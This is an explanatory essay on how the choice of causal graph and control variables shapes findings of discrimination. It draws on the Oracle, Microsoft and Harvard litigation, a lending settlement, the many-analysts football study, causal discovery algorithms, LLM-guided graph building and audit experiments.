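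Job title therefore accounts for 3.5 of the 6.3 points. If titles reflect only the work people do, the unexplained gap is 2.8 percent. If discrimination caused all the title differences behind those 3.5 points, 6.3 percent is the better figure. Supporting a figure in between requires evidence about how Microsoft assigned titles, which another regression of pay on title won't provide.

Women at Oracle also brought a private suit, *Jewett v. Oracle*, in California. Their economist, David Neumark, calculated that women earned on average over $13,000 a year less than men in the same job code, Oracle's own classification of work. Oracle objected that the class covered about 200 codes. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *Recent developments in gender-discrimination class actions*, the judge nonetheless allowed the claim to proceed as a class action at that stage because Oracle's central decision-makers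 had grouped employees by shared skills, knowledge and responsibility. A jury could therefore decide whether jobs within a code were substantially similar.

Comparing people within job codes addresses part of the objection on which OFCCP lost, but job code could be a tainted variable for the same reason as career level.

#### Why OFCCP did not appeal

In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement by OFCCP Director Craig Leen Regarding Updates Between OFCCP and Oracle* (2020), Leen gave two reasons for not appealing. He thought the agency would probably lose, since Clark had relied heavily on the credibility of witnesses and the lack of supporting qualitative evidence. OFCCP had also stopped evaluating pay in the way Clark rejected. In return, Oracle agreed to drop a separate lawsuit challenging the agency's power to enforce the rules, and OFCCP closed some pending audits of the company.

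The Department's own lawyers had advised it to appeal. Its most senior civil-rights attorney warned in a memo of 13 November 2020 that not appealing would create "significant obstacles", according to Bloomberg Law's *DOL Dropped Oracle Case Against Advice From In-House Lawyers* (2020). But an appeal was also risky because, as Wilkinson and Cohen pointed out, a loss before the Department's review board would bind the agency much more than one judge's recommended decision. OFCCP had already lost a similar case against Analogic, where another judge found that the agency's expert had not considered the factors the company used to set pay.

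On 21 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the legal basis for the case, so OFCCP can no longer bring pay cases under it. Title VII still forbids pay discrimination, and the same arguments about job level and work performed arise under it.

### The Harvard admissions case

In the litigation over Harvard's admissions, the two sides' experts had the same unusually detailed records but disagreed about which variables to control for. Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group that opposes racial preferences, sued Harvard in 2014, claiming, among other things, that it penalised Asian American applicants relative to white ones. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University analysed six years of applications for SFFA, and David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, analysed them for Harvard.

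Much of their disagreement concerned the personal rating, a score that Harvard's admissions staff gave for qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership. The staff based it on essays, recommendations and interview reports. On average, Asian American applicants had stronger academic records than white applicants but lower personal ratings.

Arcidiacono left the personal rating out of his preferred model because he thought race had affected it. Asian American applicants received lower ratings than their other characteristics predicted, while Black and Hispanic applicants received higher ones. Alumni interviewers, who had usually met the applicants, gave Asian Americans personal scores comparable to those of white applicants. This suggested to him that the lower ratings came from the admissions office rather than the applicants' personalities.

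Card kept the personal rating in his model. He argued that the admissions staff had read essays and letters that the experts' data did not capture, so dropping the rating would discard the only measure of some real differences between applicants. He also objected that Arcidiacono was selective about which ratings to drop. Asian American applicants received higher academic and extracurricular ratings than their measured characteristics predicted, yet Arcidiacono kept those ratings in his model. Card argued that if an unexplained difference proves bias in one rating, it should count as bias in the others too.

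Both experts' accounts imply that Asian American applicants will have lower personal ratings after controlling for the available data. To tell which account is right, someone would need the material the readers saw. For example, new readers could rate the same essays and letters with every sign of race removed. The letters could still be biased, since a teacher may describe an Asian American student less warmly than an equally likeable white one.

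Arcidiacono and Card also disagreed about which applicants to include. Recruited athletes, children of alumni, children of Harvard staff and applicants on a special list kept by the dean made up about 5 percent of applicants but around 30 percent of those admitted. Arcidiacono excluded them from his main analysis because Harvard treated them so differently. Card included them because they competed for the same places before the same committee. If Harvard penalised only Asian American applicants outside these groups, the average penalty would be smaller in Card's sample than in Arcidiacono's, and both experts could be right about the populations they studied.

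| | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out as affected by race | Included as a measure of real differences |
| Athletes, children of alumni and staff, dean's list | Left out of the main model | Included |
| Parents' occupation | Left out because the recorded categories changed implausibly between years | Included |
| Six years of data | Pooled | Analysed year by year |
| Effect of being Asian American instead of white | A substantial penalty | No statistically significant penalty |

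Arcidiacono illustrated his estimate with an Asian American man who was not from a poor family and whose record gave him a 25 percent chance of admission. If he were white, the same record would have given him a 35 percent chance. In *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (2022), Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom later estimated that Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19 percent higher rate without the penalty against them. Controlling for the personal rating removed less than half of that penalty, so the rating can't be the only choice that made the two experts' results differ.

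#### How the courts used the estimates

Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She considered models with and without the personal rating, and agreed with Card about including athletes, children of alumni and the other special groups. She accepted that Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings even after controlling for any reasonable set of measured characteristics. She thought teachers' and counsellors' recommendations might explain part of that, and she did not rule out some implicit bias. She found no significant penalty in admissions when the model included the rating. The model without it did show a penalty, but she considered it too small to prove that Harvard intended to discriminate, particularly since SFFA had not produced an application file that showed hostility to Asian Americans. An appeals court upheld her decision in 2020.

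The Supreme Court reversed the ruling for Harvard in June 2023 without resolving the experts' dispute. Harvard openly gave weight to race to admit more Black and Hispanic students, so nobody contested that race had a direct effect on admission. The Court had to decide whether this use of race was lawful. It held that it was not, partly because Harvard's goals were too vague for courts to measure and its programme had no logical end point.

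Chief Justice Roberts did use statistics, but they concerned the effect of race on admissions as a whole. He cited a finding that considering race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1 percent. That figure compares Harvard's actual policy with one that ignores race. It could be correct even if Harvard treated Asian American and white applicants identically, because preferences for other groups leave fewer places for both. He also noted that a Black applicant in the fourth-lowest academic decile had a 12.8 percent chance of admission, compared with 12.7 percent for an Asian American applicant in the top decile. This comparison supports the claim that race mattered a great deal, but it has no bearing on whether the personal rating was tainted.

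### A lender's use of school default rates

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. Earnest's model for student-loan refinancing applications used the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. Campbell alleged, among other things, that using this rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white ones to be refused or to get worse terms.

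A lender can justify using a college's default rate by arguing that, if people from some colleges default more often, an applicant's college helps predict whether she will repay. In terms of a graph, the attorney general objects to a path from race to the lending decision. Race affects which college a person attends, partly through family wealth and the history of segregation, and the college's default rate then affects the decision. Two applicants with the same income and credit history could get different terms because of how other people from their colleges had repaid their loans.

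Some of this can be tested. A college's default rate may not predict how people who refinance will repay, because it includes students who dropped out, while many people who refinance have a degree and a steady job. The lender could compare borrowers with the same income, debts and credit history who went to colleges with different default rates. If they repaid equally well, the college's default rate would add nothing to the lender's predictions, and the business justification for using it would fail. If borrowers from high-default colleges repaid less often, the lender would have a factual basis for its defence. People could still disagree about whether the lender should use the rate, because the extra risk might exist only because those borrowers' parents had less money to help them through a bad month.

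The attorney general also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants with certain immigration statuses. The dispute was over whether the lender could justify the rule. It needed less statistical work because such a rule is visible in the lender's system and its effect on the people it excludes is certain.

Earnest agreed to set up a system for testing its models and overseeing their use. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether college default rates were an allowed variable. The settlement shows what one state regulator objected to and what one company would accept, but lenders elsewhere can't treat it as a precedent on the variable.

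### Twenty-nine teams and one data set

Litigants have a reason to choose controls that favour them, but analysts with no client can also reach different answers, as Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues showed in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018). They gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had played under during their careers. Two people had rated each player's skin tone from a photograph.

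The teams expressed their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31 percent higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect against dark-skinned players.

The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates. Only one covariate, the player's position, appeared in more than half of the analyses. Like department in the Berkeley study, position may be a mediator, because coaches may be more likely to put players of one skin tone in defence, where they may commit more fouls that earn a red card. Controlling for position makes sense when studying how referees treat players, but not when studying how skin tone affects a player's whole career. A pay auditor has to make the same choice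 about whether to control for job level.

Controlling for club was more problematic because the data gave each player's club in a single season, while the red cards came from his whole career. An analyst who controlled for club would often have grouped players by a later club than the one they played for when a referee sent them off.

The physician behind Sensible Medicine's *Study of the Week* wrote that he was at first struck by how many ways there were to analyse one data set. Many readers drew a broader conclusion, that social scientists can get almost any answer from the same numbers. Auspurg and Brüderl disputed this in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021). They argued that the teams analysing the data had answered different questions because the one they received was unclear. It could be the descriptive question of whether dark-skinned players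 get more red cards, or the causal question of whether referees punish a player more harshly because of his skin colour, and the causal question needs different controls. When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data with a precise question and used causal reasoning to choose the controls, they got only a narrow range of estimates.

This is a good reply to the claim that analysts can't agree on anything, and it suggests that a regulator and a firm should write down the effect they want to measure before they argue about regressions. Doing so would have helped at Harvard, where one expert studied ordinary applicants and the other studied all applicants. It would have helped less at Oracle, because the parties could have agreed to measure the effect of sex on pay for similar work and still disagreed about what made work similar and how employees came to do it.

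Estimates that fall within a narrow range can still all be wrong. The football data did not record fouls, so no team could compare players who had committed the same offence. If players with darker skin fouled more or less often for reasons that position and the other covariates did not capture, even teams that agreed on the question and the controls would all have made the same mistake about the referees.

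## Can data show which graph is right?

The parties in the Oracle and Harvard cases disagreed about which variables affected which others. Since the 1990s, statisticians and computer scientists have written algorithms meant to infer causal graphs from data, an approach called causal discovery. These algorithms can find some arrows, but they often cannot determine the arrow that a finding of discrimination depends on.

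Many of them use tests of conditional independence. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if the same is true among people who share a value of the third.

### Three graphs that fit one table

US credit law protects marital status, which is $A$ in this invented example. Half the applicants are married ($A=1$) and half are unmarried ($A=0$). $V$ is whether an applicant has a steady job, which 75 percent of married applicants and 25 percent of unmarried ones do. The lender approves 80 percent of applicants with a steady job and 40 percent of the rest, whatever their marital status. It therefore approves 70 percent of married applicants and 50 percent of unmarried ones, but there is no gap between married and unmarried applicants with the same job status.

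| Graph | Marital status and approval, overall | Among people with the same job status | Total effect of marriage on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A\to V\to D$ | Associated | Independent | 20 points |
| $A\leftarrow V\to D$ | Associated | Independent | 0 |
| $A\leftarrow V\leftarrow D$ | Associated | Independent | 0 |
| $A\to V\leftarrow D$ | Independent | Associated | 0 |

The records rule out the last graph, in which the job is a collider. They can't distinguish the other three, which form a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Each graph in the class corresponds to a different way of writing the same probabilities:

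$$P(A,V,D)=P(A)P(V\mid A)P(D\mid V)=P(V)P(A\mid V)P(D\mid V)=P(D)P(V\mid D)P(A\mid V)$$

For example, the share of applicants who are married, have a steady job and get a loan is $0.5\times0.75\times0.8=0.30$ by the first expression and $0.6\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times0.75=0.30$ by the last. As with the earlier loan table, data on more applicants wouldn't help the auditor choose among the graphs.

Time order can rule out some graphs in the class. The lender decides after the applicant has found a job, so approval can't cause the job. If the files also show that applicants married before they found their jobs, only the chain from marriage to job to approval remains. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (Bang, Witte and colleagues, 2024) gives the same result for any three variables with this pattern measured at three different times. Dates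 can also settle the direction of arrows between variables from the same period, because fixing one arrow may force others, as *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) explains.

But dates can only rule out one direction for an arrow. According to *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025), time order doesn't show whether two variables are linked at all. It also doesn't rule out a hidden common cause. If people from richer families marry more often and also find steady jobs more easily, marriage could come before the job without affecting it. The total effect of marriage on approval would then be zero instead of 20 points.

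Independence tests are even less useful for the earlier loan table, in which women had lower approval rates overall but higher ones within each income band. Each pair of variables among sex, income and approval is associated, whether or not the auditor controls for the third. All six loop-free graphs with an arrow between every pair fit that pattern. Knowing that approval came last leaves two graphs, one with an arrow from sex to income and one with that arrow reversed. The first gave the earlier total effect of 11 points against women, and the second gave the effect of 4 points in their favour.

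The number of candidate graphs also grows very fast with the number of variables. Six variables allow more than three million, according to *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience*.

### How the algorithms choose arrows

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, can sometimes recover a whole graph without any dates. Suppose that sex and a local factory closure both affect people's credit scores, that closures affect men and women equally often, and that a lender looks only at the score. An example of the same shape in Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, shows how PC would proceed:

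1. It joins every pair of variables with a plain line, which gives six lines.
2. It deletes the line between sex and closure, because they are independent. It also deletes the lines from sex to approval and from closure to approval, because each pair is independent among people with the same score.
3. Three lines remain, and all of them meet at the score. Sex and closure were independent before PC controlled for the score, so the score must be a collider between them, and PC draws arrows from both into the score.
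4. If approval also had an arrow into the score, sex and approval would have been independent before PC controlled for the score. They weren't, so the last arrow runs from the score to approval.

PC assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables. The FCI algorithm drops that assumption. It draws a double-headed arrow where it detects a hidden common cause, and a circle at the end of a line where it can't determine whether an arrowhead belongs. In the marriage example, it would put circles at both ends of every line, so the auditor would learn which variables are linked but not the direction of any link.

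GES instead scores graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. It adds links until no addition improves the score, then removes links until no removal does. With the usual scores, all the graphs in an equivalence class score the same, so GES can't choose among them either.

Binkytė and colleagues tested all three algorithms on 100,000 simulated records from a graph with six variables and seven arrows. Each algorithm got four arrows right and left the other three without a direction, and more data would not have changed that. A fourth algorithm, LiNGAM, can orient every arrow if the relationships are linear and the random noise does not follow a bell curve. It recovered the true graph when the noise met that condition, but when the noise followed a bell curve, it still gave every arrow a direction and produced the wrong graph.

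PC, FCI and GES make a strong assumption called faithfulness, which is that variables are independent in the data only because of the graph's structure, not because effects happen to cancel out. Discrimination can violate this. In the earlier payment-history example, the lender penalised women, but their cleaner records exactly offset the penalty, so approval rates were equal. PC would delete the line between sex and approval because the two are independent in the data. It would then treat payment history as a collider and infer that approval affects people's earlier payments. An auditor could use dates to reject that inference, but not to restore the line between sex and approval. In a modest sample, the effects don't have to cancel exactly, because a test can easily miss a small gap.

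Real samples cause other problems. Bang and colleagues explain that PC uses the result of each test to choose later ones, so an early mistake can spread through the graph. The basic version can also give different graphs depending on the order in which it considers the variables. Glymour and colleagues add that these methods generally provide no margin of error for the graph.

Experts aren't obviously better than algorithms at finding the right graph. Bang and colleagues describe a study of depression in early old age in which graphs from several experts and an algorithm differed considerably. But the experts later found some of the algorithm's links plausible, which suggests that an auditor can use causal discovery to find explanations worth investigating.

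### What happens to the findings

In 2023, Binkytė and colleagues gave an early demonstration of how much the choice of algorithm affects findings of discrimination. They used records about defendants in Broward County, the source of the COMPAS dispute, with five variables: race, sex, age, prior offences and violent reoffending within two years. They set the algorithms to place race, sex and age first, prior offences second and reoffending last, which left open the directions of any arrows among race, sex and age.

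The estimated total effect of race on reoffending ranged from 5 to 12.5 percentage points. The highest estimate is the raw disparity, which is the right measure if race affects both age and sex. The lowest comes from a graph in which age and sex are confounders. FCI could produce that graph, but PC and GES couldn't, because arrows from age and sex into race would have made race a collider, contrary to the independences those two algorithms had found.

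The researchers divided the indirect effect by labelling each mediator as "explaining" (allowed) or "redlining" (an unacceptable proxy). They labelled prior offences as explaining, and age and sex as redlining. They counted a whole path as legitimate if it contained at least one explaining variable, which is the same rule that Kilbertus and colleagues' skeptic uses.

Indirect discrimination, the part that ran only through redlining variables, was 0.096 against non-white defendants when the graph had race affecting both age and sex. When the researchers reversed the arrow between race and age, it became 0.064 in their favour. The result also depends on how the variables are labelled. Someone who thinks biased policing inflated the records of non-white defendants could relabel prior offences as redlining, and everything that had counted as explained would then count as discrimination.

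This shows that changing a single arrow can change the method's result, but it's weaker evidence of real uncertainty about Broward County. Neither race nor age causes the other, though they may be correlated because of who lives in the county or whom the police arrest. An analyst using the Standard Fairness Model, which treats age and sex as confounders here, would reject the graph behind the 0.125 figure without running any algorithm. The study also measured effects on reoffending itself, so it didn't test whether COMPAS or a judge treated anyone unfairly.

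The same problem arose with Adult, a set of 32,561 US census records that researchers often use to study fairness in predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Binkytė and colleagues labelled age and marital status as redlining variables and education as an explaining variable. With the PC and FCI graphs, indirect discrimination against women ranged from -0.003 to 0.184. The lower figure comes from a graph in which age affects sex, and the higher one from a graph in which sex affects age. Neither effect makes biological sense, but sex and age might be correlated in these records because men and women stay in paid work until different ages, in which case the correlation comes from who is in the data.

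Every estimate of the total effect on Adult indicated a disadvantage for women, and the GES estimates ranged only from 0.157 to 0.196. The division of that disadvantage between acceptable and unacceptable paths varied much more from graph to graph.

*Causal Humility*, published in October 2026, applied PC, GES and FCI to Adult again, with more variables. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths. GES also found a direct path from sex but none from race. FCI found only one complete path from a protected attribute to income, starting from marital status. No path appeared in all three graphs.

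In the earlier study, the researchers left out occupation and race and imposed a time order, and PC and GES found no direct arrow from sex to income. The same algorithms therefore produced opposite findings about direct discrimination from the same census records, depending on how the researchers prepared the data. A company could try several sets of variables and report the most favourable graph. *Causal Humility* proposes recording such disagreements in a document called a Causal Card, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) combines the results from many discovered graphs.

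The heart-failure study, *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (March 2026), compared a graph from FCI with one from a medical expert. It used each graph to estimate the effect of gender on death from the records of 299 patients. With the expert's graph, the direct effect was -6.88 percent and the indirect effect was -4.48 percent. With FCI's graph, they were +3.17 and +5.03 percent. These changes of sign could easily be noise, because the standard deviations of the expert-graph estimates were above 39 percentage points.

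The standard deviations were below 10 points with FCI's graph, but that doesn't make it the better graph. FCI kept only one mediator, ejection fraction (a measure of how well the heart pumps), and treated the other variables as confounders, so there was less to estimate. A standard deviation calculated from one graph also doesn't account for uncertainty about the graph itself.

In the study, the expert's graph had 27 links, and the four algorithms the researchers tried found between 6 and 10 of them. Some of the links they missed may not be real, because the graph came from a single expert and the medical literature and contained loops, which a causal graph can't have. Still, 299 patients are probably too few for an algorithm to find most of the relationships that doctors believe in.

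### Asking a language model for the graph

A language model can use the meanings of variable names such as "sex", "education" and "income" to propose arrows that the data don't determine. Zanna and Sano (2025) tested this in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, using simulated data based on the Adult dataset. They drew a graph with 28 arrows, including direct ones from sex and race to income, and added noise and a hidden variable. Their method queries a language model about one pair of variables at a time. It chooses the next pair based on how strongly the two variables are associated, how confident the model was in its earlier answers and how often it has already queried that pair.

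The new method produced 17 arrows. Of these, 79 percent were right, and they included 46 percent of the true arrows. GES found 58 percent of the true arrows, but only 37 percent of the arrows it produced were right. More important for an audit, the new method was the only one that found both direct arrows to income without adding a false one from age. PC and GES missed both direct arrows, and two simpler ways of querying a language model added the false arrow from age.

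The result is less impressive than it looks, because Zanna and Sano based their graph on earlier fairness research. A model trained on text about unequal pay will tend to predict that sex and race affect income, regardless of the data. A harder test would simulate an employer that ignored sex and check whether the method still drew an arrow from sex to income. Zanna and Sano themselves warn that a model's answers may reflect stereotypes.

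A language model can also leave out the arrow that matters. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) asked a model for several complete graphs, merged the best ones and asked the model to improve the result. They tested this on an Alzheimer's disease graph with 11 variables and 19 arrows, in which sex affects cognitive test scores only through brain volume. Their graphs differed from the correct one by 9.4 arrows on average, compared with 13.0 and 17.8 for two simpler methods.

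All five of their graphs nevertheless missed the effect of sex on the test score. In four of them, sex had no arrows, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. In three runs, the model removed every remaining arrow from sex in response to the final request for improvements, which included an instruction to remove weakly justified arrows. Across all three methods, the conclusion about sex was wrong in 12 of 15 runs, and in one run of the simplest method the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

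Nagesh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, and the best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. But the usual accuracy scores count all arrows equally. Here a single missing arrow, from sex to brain volume, lowered the score by one point out of 19 but removed the whole effect. An audit that uses such a graph should check the paths from the protected attribute separately.

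### What the Berkeley data can reject

Often an auditor only wants to know whether the graph has an arrow from $A$ to $D$, and sometimes she can test that directly. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) examines what such tests can show. In 1973, Berkeley's graduate departments admitted about 44 percent of 8,442 male applicants and 35 percent of 4,321 female applicants. Because the gap disappeared within departments, the original researchers concluded that the admissions committees had not discriminated.

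If no hidden variable affects both the choice of department ($V$) and admission ($D$), a significant difference between men's and women's admission rates within departments would show that sex ($A$) directly affected admission. The lack of such a difference doesn't rule out a direct effect, which may cancel out in the data or be too small to detect.

The statistician William Kruskal objected in the 1970s that a hidden variable, such as an applicant's state of residence, might well affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Technical skill could also affect both. If such a variable exists, comparing men and women within a department could create a false difference or hide a real one.

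Bhadane and colleagues found a test that still works. It assumes that hidden factors such as skill have the same distribution among men and women. Suppose sex has no direct effect on admission. For any department $v$, some share of all applicants would get in if they applied, and the rest would not. The share who would get in must be at least as large as the share of men who applied to $v$ and got in, and at least as large as the same share of women. Similarly, the share who would not get in must be at least as large as the share of either sex who applied to $v$ and were unsuccessful. These two shares of applicants add up to 1, so

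$$\max_a P(V=v,D=1\mid A=a)+\max_a P(V=v,D=0\mid A=a)\le 1$$

If 60 percent of all male applicants applied to one department and were admitted, while 50 percent of all female applicants applied there and were rejected, the two shares would add up to 110 percent. Under these assumptions, a total above 100 percent means that sex must have directly affected admission.

The Berkeley data pass this test. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data from the six largest departments and found no violation. But the test is easy to pass, because the sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of the men or more than half of the women apply to the same department, which seldom happens in a university with many departments.

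The data also put only loose limits on the direct effect. If everyone applied to department $v$, the effect of being male instead of female on the admission rate would lie between

$$P(D=1,V=v\mid A=1)+P(D=0,V=v\mid A=0)-1$$

and

$$1-P(D=0,V=v\mid A=1)-P(D=1,V=v\mid A=0)$$

For example, suppose 20 percent of men and 20 percent of women applied to a department, which admitted half of each group. For each sex, the probability of applying and being admitted is then 0.1, as is the probability of applying and being rejected. The effect could be anywhere from 80 percentage points against men to 80 in their favour. Those extremes would require bizarre hidden differences between applicants, but the records don't rule them out.

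A graph with an arrow from sex to admission fits the Berkeley records, and so does a graph without one. Bhadane and colleagues therefore call the fairness of Berkeley's admissions "undecidable" from these data. The original researchers may still have been right, but they relied on the assumption that no important hidden variable affected both department and admission.

### What experiments settle

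Glymour and colleagues read an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ as a prediction that $Y$ will change if someone forces $X$ to change while holding every other variable in the graph fixed. Pearl imagined an experiment that would have answered the Berkeley question, in which every female applicant keeps her choice of department but writes "male" on the form. Such an experiment tests an arrow without relying on the rest of the graph.

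When a firm uses an automated model, an auditor can come close to Pearl's experiment by running each woman's application through the model twice, the second time with the sex field changed to male. In the earlier loan table, women's approval rate was 4 points higher than men's within each income band, possibly because women in each band were more reliable. Changing the sex field would settle whether that was the reason, because everything else in the application, including any sign of reliability, stays the same. If approvals fell by 4 points, the lender's model would be favouring women. If nothing changed, the difference would have to come from other information in the applications.

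The auditor has to test the system the firm actually uses. If loan officers can overrule the model, its output isn't the final decision. She should also check that the altered applications make sense. A file describing a man returning from maternity leave may get a strange score that reveals little about how the model treats real men.

If the model has no sex field, the field can't be changed and its direct effect is zero by construction, but the model may still rely on proxies for sex. Bohren and colleagues give the example of an employer that ignores race but considers criminal records, in a place where biased policing has given Black people more of them. Changing the race on an application would not change the employer's decision, even though the employer would turn away more Black applicants than equally qualified white ones.

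To measure the effect of race through criminal records, the auditor would also have to change each applicant's record to what it would have been if the police had treated everyone alike, and she wouldn't know what that was. For the same reason, changing only the sex field in the loan example leaves out the 15 points that run through income.

When people make the decisions, researchers can send employers matched applications. They randomly assign the résumés names that suggest different races or sexes, then compare how many replies each group gets. Bohren and colleagues describe such studies as measuring the effect of perceived race or sex with other characteristics held fixed. Because the names are random, they have no systematic connection with the quality of the résumés, including aspects nobody measured, so no confounder can explain a large difference in replies.

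A résumé experiment gives much stronger evidence of a direct effect than a regression on a firm's records, but its scope is narrow. It covers only the employer's first reply, not the interview or salary, and only the kinds of résumés the researchers wrote. A name may also suggest social class, so an employer who responds to class could appear to respond to race. A study of many employers may show discrimination in an industry without sending enough applications to any one firm to support a case against that firm.

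Matched-application studies also miss the effects of earlier discrimination on real applicants, because the researchers give both groups the same qualifications. Suppose 50 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of equally able Black applicants get a first job. Later employers ignore race and call back 30 percent of applicants with experience and 10 percent of those without it. They therefore call back $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.1=20$ percent of white applicants and $0.3\times0.3+0.7\times0.1=16$ percent of Black applicants, but a matched-application study of these employers would find no gap.

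Bohren and colleagues developed the iterated audit to measure the missing 4 points. It follows discrimination through several rounds of hiring, and they used it in a field experiment to show how racial discrimination can accumulate. In a second experiment, they found that differences in how people write recommendation letters for men and women can lead to discrimination in hiring for science and engineering jobs.

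An iterated audit can therefore measure part of an indirect effect, which an ordinary matched-application study can't. But it covers only the earlier decisions the researchers include. An audit that starts with people's first jobs won't measure the effects of unequal schools or discrimination against their parents.

None of these experiments shows what causes the outcome $Y$. If an auditor raises the income on a loan application, the model may predict a lower risk of default, but this only shows what the model learned from past borrowers. Those with high incomes may have repaid because they had more money, or because people who keep well-paid jobs also tend to pay their bills. Approving some applicants at random wouldn't separate these explanations, because income would still be correlated with applicants' other characteristics. To find out whether income itself affects repayment, someone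 would have to give extra money to randomly chosen borrowers and see whether they defaulted less often than the rest.

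## What can be concluded when several graphs remain possible?

An auditor who can't determine which graph is right can still calculate the finding under every graph she could defend. For the earlier loan table, she would calculate it once under a graph in which sex affects income, and once under a graph in which household income affects which spouse signs the application and therefore which sex is recorded.

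| | Sex affects income | Income affects recorded sex |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 11 points against women | 4 points in women's favour |
| Direct effect | 4 points in women's favour | 4 points in women's favour |

The direct effect is the same under both graphs, so anyone who cares only about how the lender treats men and women with equal incomes doesn't need to settle the dispute. The total effect changes sign, so the auditor can't say whether women lose or gain overall. But the answer depends on a single arrow, and she can look for evidence about it. For example, she could repeat the analysis for single applicants, who have no spouse to sign the form.

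In other disputes, the estimates vary widely but have the same sign. At Microsoft, the argument over job titles affected the size of the estimated gender pay gap, and therefore any damages, but women earned less on either view.

### Why more data doesn't narrow the range

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which people end up in the data. Suppose the loan table describes 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The 95 percent interval for the total effect runs from about 7 to 15 points against women under the first graph, and from about 0 to 8 points in their favour under the second. With 100,000 of each, the intervals shrink to 10.6–11.4 points against women and 3.6–4.4 points in their favour. These intervals do not overlap, so at least one of them misses the true effect. An auditor who published only one interval would appear to know the effect to within half a point.

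Averaging the two estimates gives 3.5 points against women, which is not the effect under either graph. *CausalGuard* (2026), a method for estimating causal effects, uses a weighted average instead. It weights each candidate graph by how well it fits the data and by a language model's estimates of how likely its arrows are. It then uses separate data to set the width of an interval, which has a guaranteed chance of covering the weighted average. An auditor can use the interval to draw conclusions about the true effect only under further assumptions, including that the weight ends up on graphs that lead to the right controls. The two loan graphs fit the data equally well, so their relative weights would depend entirely on the language model.

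### Auditing with hundreds of graphs

Ten variables allow about $4.2\times10^{18}$ graphs, so an auditor can't write out every possibility by hand. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues use causal discovery to produce the list. Their procedure tests whether a trained classifier would treat people differently if their protected attribute changed:

1. Draw a new data set of the same size at random from the training data, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. Repeat this many times, for example 100.
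2. Run a discovery algorithm on each new data set, under constraints that the auditor states, such as "sex comes before income".
3. List all the graphs in each resulting equivalence class.
4. Fit a causal model to each graph, using the data set that produced it.
5. With each model, work out what every person in a separate test set would have looked like with a different protected attribute, and run the altered records through the classifier.
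6. Report the average share of decisions that changed and a 95 percent interval across the models.

The interval therefore mixes uncertainty from step 1, which shrinks as the data grow, with uncertainty from step 3, which doesn't.

Valério and colleagues first tried the procedure on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute $A$ and two other variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The classifiers used only $X_1$ and $X_2$. The table shows what happened when $A$ changed from 0 to 1 for people with a negative decision from a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees.

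| Constraint on the graphs | Share of negative decisions that became positive | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| $A$ comes before $X_1$ and $X_2$ (true) | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
| No arrow from $A$ to $X_1$ (false) | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |

The 0.210 in the first row is probably another average that is close to the value in few of the graphs. The unconstrained run produced 327 graphs, and the run that forbade the arrow from $A$ to $X_1$ produced 209, which suggests that about a third of the original graphs contained that arrow. If the share is about 0.6 in those graphs and close to zero in the rest, the average is about 0.2. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that the classifier was mildly unfair, when the individual graphs imply either severe unfairness or almost none.

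### How a narrow interval can be wrong

The third row has the narrowest interval and the wrong answer, both because its 209 models share one mistake. $A$ and $X_1$ are associated in the data, so an algorithm that may not draw an arrow from $A$ to $X_1$ will draw one from $X_1$ to $A$ instead. Changing someone's $A$ then leaves $X_1$ unchanged in every model, so the classifier receives nearly the same record and makes the same decision.

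The researchers also scored the uncertainty of the arrows among $A$ and the variables downstream of it, from 0 (the same arrows in every graph) to 1 (as unpredictable as coin flips). The score was 0.37 with the true constraint and 0.26 with the false one, so an auditor who chose the analysis with the lower score would have chosen the one with the false constraint.

The same thing can happen with a single graph. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* reports a test in which deleting the direct arrow hid almost all of the discrimination. The 95 percent interval around the wrong figure ran from 0.008 to 0.018, entirely below the framework's compliance limit of 0.05.

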